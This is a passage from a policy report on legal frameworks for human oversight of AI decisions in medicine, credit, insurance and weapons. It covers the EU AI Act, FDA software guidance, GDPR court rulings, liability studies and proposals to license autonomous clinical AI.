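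The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider builds some safeguards into the product and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. A vendor whose software lets nobody reject a mark would be failing in its duty as a provider. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a risk, report serious incidents, and tell people when a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses helps to make decisions about them. A hospital that gives radiologists ten seconds per scan would arguably be failing to support its overseers as the Act requires.

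Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short to evaluate overrides on slow-growing nodules, so a hospital should keep the logs longer if data protection law allows.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where someone could be detained because of a false match.

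None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them in an amending law published in July, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as employment and critical infrastructure
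- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products

Medical devices are in the second group, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Under EU law, a company is presumed to comply if it follows the official standards, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Providers therefore have no official standard for human oversight to follow. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed the problem.

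### When US law treats software as a medical device

US law gives developers a commercial reason to let clinicians check a recommendation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so its maker does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force, explains the four conditions. The software must:

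1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace
2. work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines
3. support the clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it
4. let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software

Because of the first condition, a nodule detector is a device no matter how well its results can be explained. The fourth condition matters for software that works from patient records. An additive model could meet it by showing how many points each fact about the patient added to the score.

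But the FDA does not require an interpretable model. It recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data and the validation results, along with the relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. These recommendations also apply to complex and proprietary software. A physician could read all of this and still not know why an opaque model chose one antibiotic over another. The FDA notes that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient is helpful, but the exemption depends more on good documentation than on interpretability.

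The clinician also needs time to review the recommendation, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition. A program that predicts heart attacks and strokes from a few routine measurements can be exempt from device regulation, but not if it predicts them for the next 24 hours. Alarms for stroke and sepsis still count as devices (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*).

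The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software failed the third condition if it supported urgent decisions or gave one specific recommendation. The FDA was concerned that such software was more likely to replace the clinician's judgement, according to C&M Health Law's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The FDA now considers urgency under the fourth condition instead. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

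Critics had complained that the 2022 version of the guidance added requirements that are not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA did not ask for public comment on the revision. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

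A weakness of the new exception is that software could overlook a patient's kidney disease and present the wrong antibiotic as the only suitable choice. But the old preference for lists was not clearly safer, since GPT-4's ranked lists misled radiologists more often than its single diagnoses did. The FDA's evidence on automation bias is also thin. The agency cites one conference paper from 2004 for its claim that urgency makes the bias worse.

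For exempt software, the clinician's review replaces the FDA's. The exemption's safety therefore depends on how well clinicians catch the software's errors, and the maker does not have to measure how well they do.

### Credit scores and insurance denials

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

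An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score would therefore struggle to argue that its staff make the real decision.

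In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that such a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A lender with a short points system could meet this duty much more easily than one with an opaque model.

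Some US states have similar rules for health insurers. Since January 2025, California has barred AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent licensed professional must make these decisions after considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually.

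Requiring only a reviewer's signature would achieve little. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that physicians at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. California's requirement to consider the patient's history is stronger than a requirement to sign, but only if regulators check how long reviewers take and which records they open.

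### Human control of weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems, and no treaty specifies how much control people must keep over an autonomous weapon. The laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean a person must approve each target.

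Supporters of a treaty on AI weapons hoped for progress in November 2026 at a Geneva conference on the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer's plan for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, ending with a draft treaty in 2028. In late October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

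But the convention's 128 member states could not agree to negotiate a legally binding text, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most others want. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that the governments agreed that experts should draw up rules over the next two years, but left open whether these would be binding.

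Any such rules will have to define what a person must do before approving an attack. A rule that required only human approval might not have prevented the strike on the Minab school, because the US commander said that people always made the final decision.

### Whether oversight rules protect the public

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green argues that the policies can therefore do harm. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that an official checks its output, and both the agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for the algorithm itself.

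Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system is legal can depend on human involvement. The Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person. It allows systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if objective facts already link the person to it. This safeguard offers little protection if the official does little more than confirm the system's output.

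Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system. The court in Dane County would have had trouble meeting these requirements, because its judge's decisions were no more accurate with the risk tool than without it.

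In the same trial, the judge did better than the tool would have done alone, which is evidence against the broader claim that people cannot supervise algorithms. Green's proposal still holds despite this objection because it requires evidence about each system. A harder problem is that small agencies have too few cases for a precise test, so they would need to share tests or rely on results from similar places.

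The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with who takes the blame afterwards. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. In two of Elish's cases, Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, the operators made serious mistakes, but misleading instruments or lack of practice had made those mistakes more likely.

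MIT Technology Review applies the idea to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber, whose software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The driver was at fault, but people are bad at watching a system that rarely needs them, and blaming her alone would leave the next driver with the same problem.

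Defenders of a named human decision-maker can reply that people who are refused a loan or bail need someone who must listen and has the power to change the result. If the system has overlooked a decisive fact, the equivalent of a broken leg, they can point it out to that person. Without such a person, they may have to argue with a vendor that has no duty to answer. Parsons and Rodman similarly argue that someone must be responsible for the decision.

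The reply is persuasive, but it does not follow from it that the same person must check every output as it appears. A bank could let a model assess routine applications and appoint an official to hear appeals, with enough time and the authority to reverse a refusal. Appeals work well when people know that a decision has harmed them, but a patient whose cancer was missed does not know there is anything to contest, so a hospital also needs audits.

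Elish's objection suggests that an organisation should hold an expert responsible for missing an error only if the expert had the information, time and authority to catch it. Otherwise, responsibility should fall on whoever chose the system and set the pace of work.

### How liability affects the clinician's choice

Fear of a lawsuit can affect whether clinicians override an AI, even when they are sure of the diagnosis. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, lists malpractice responsibility among the unsettled questions about autonomous medicine. American courts generally ask whether the clinician met the professional standard of care and, if not, whether that failure caused the injury. Neither following an AI's advice nor overruling it is a complete defence.

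Evidence from mock jurors suggests that rejecting an AI's correct warning increases the risk of being found liable. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 percent sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56 percent if the radiologist had used no AI and 50 percent if the AI had missed it too.

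This can push radiologists to accept marks they would otherwise dismiss. Suppose a radiologist wants to dismiss 60 of an AI's marks, one of which is a cancer. If a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as a needless follow-up, dismissing them all does 10 units of harm and reporting them all does 59, so patients are better off if the radiologist dismisses them. But a missed cancer with the AI's mark on file could lead to a lawsuit, and needless follow-ups rarely do.

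Liability can instead encourage physicians to reject the AI's advice when it recommends something unusual, such as a dose above the guideline. A physician who follows such advice departs from customary practice and will have to defend the choice if the patient is harmed. Jurors may be more forgiving than physicians expect. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Physicians reduced their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care, but rejecting its advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection.

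Both experiments used short written cases, so their results may not hold for real juries, which hear expert witnesses and lawyers for both sides. Still, a hospital that wants clinicians to override the AI when they honestly disagree with it should have them record a brief reason when they reject a warning, and should support them in court if the reason was sound.

The law can also shift some of the cost to the manufacturer. The EU's revised product liability directive, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

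### Licensing AI to practise alone

If an AI treats patients without a clinician reviewing each case, the law needs some other way to decide whether it is competent. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, raised the idea of licensing AI much as states license physicians. They were writing while Congress considered a bill to let AI prescribe drugs without human approval. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel set out a detailed scheme in *JAMA* in April 2026, which Bergman explained to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania:

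1. The AI takes the three US medical licensing exams and any relevant specialty exams, and must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works under supervision in a clinic, as physicians do in residency, while clinicians review its cases.
3. It receives a licence for a defined set of tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
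4. It must renew the licence every year or two, and monitoring continues in between.

A new federal office would run the scheme using fees from developers, and its certification would bind the states. Bergman would leave the states to regulate matters such as supervision and insurance coverage. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would instead have each state license autonomous AI as a new type of healthcare provider. Utah already allows AI to prescribe some drugs.

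The exams would exclude few of today's leading models, so most of the protection would have to come from the supervised period and would depend on its length. If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95 percent confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. The reviewers should also judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, because automation bias could otherwise make the AI look safer than it is.

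Licensing would deal with part of Elish's objection. The clinic that deploys the AI would carry much of the responsibility, and no clinician would sign off each case and take the blame. The AI is supposed to hand over cases that look serious or fall outside its licence, but like any deferral system, it would not hand over cases it is confidently wrong about. The licence should therefore also require random audits of the cases the AI keeps.
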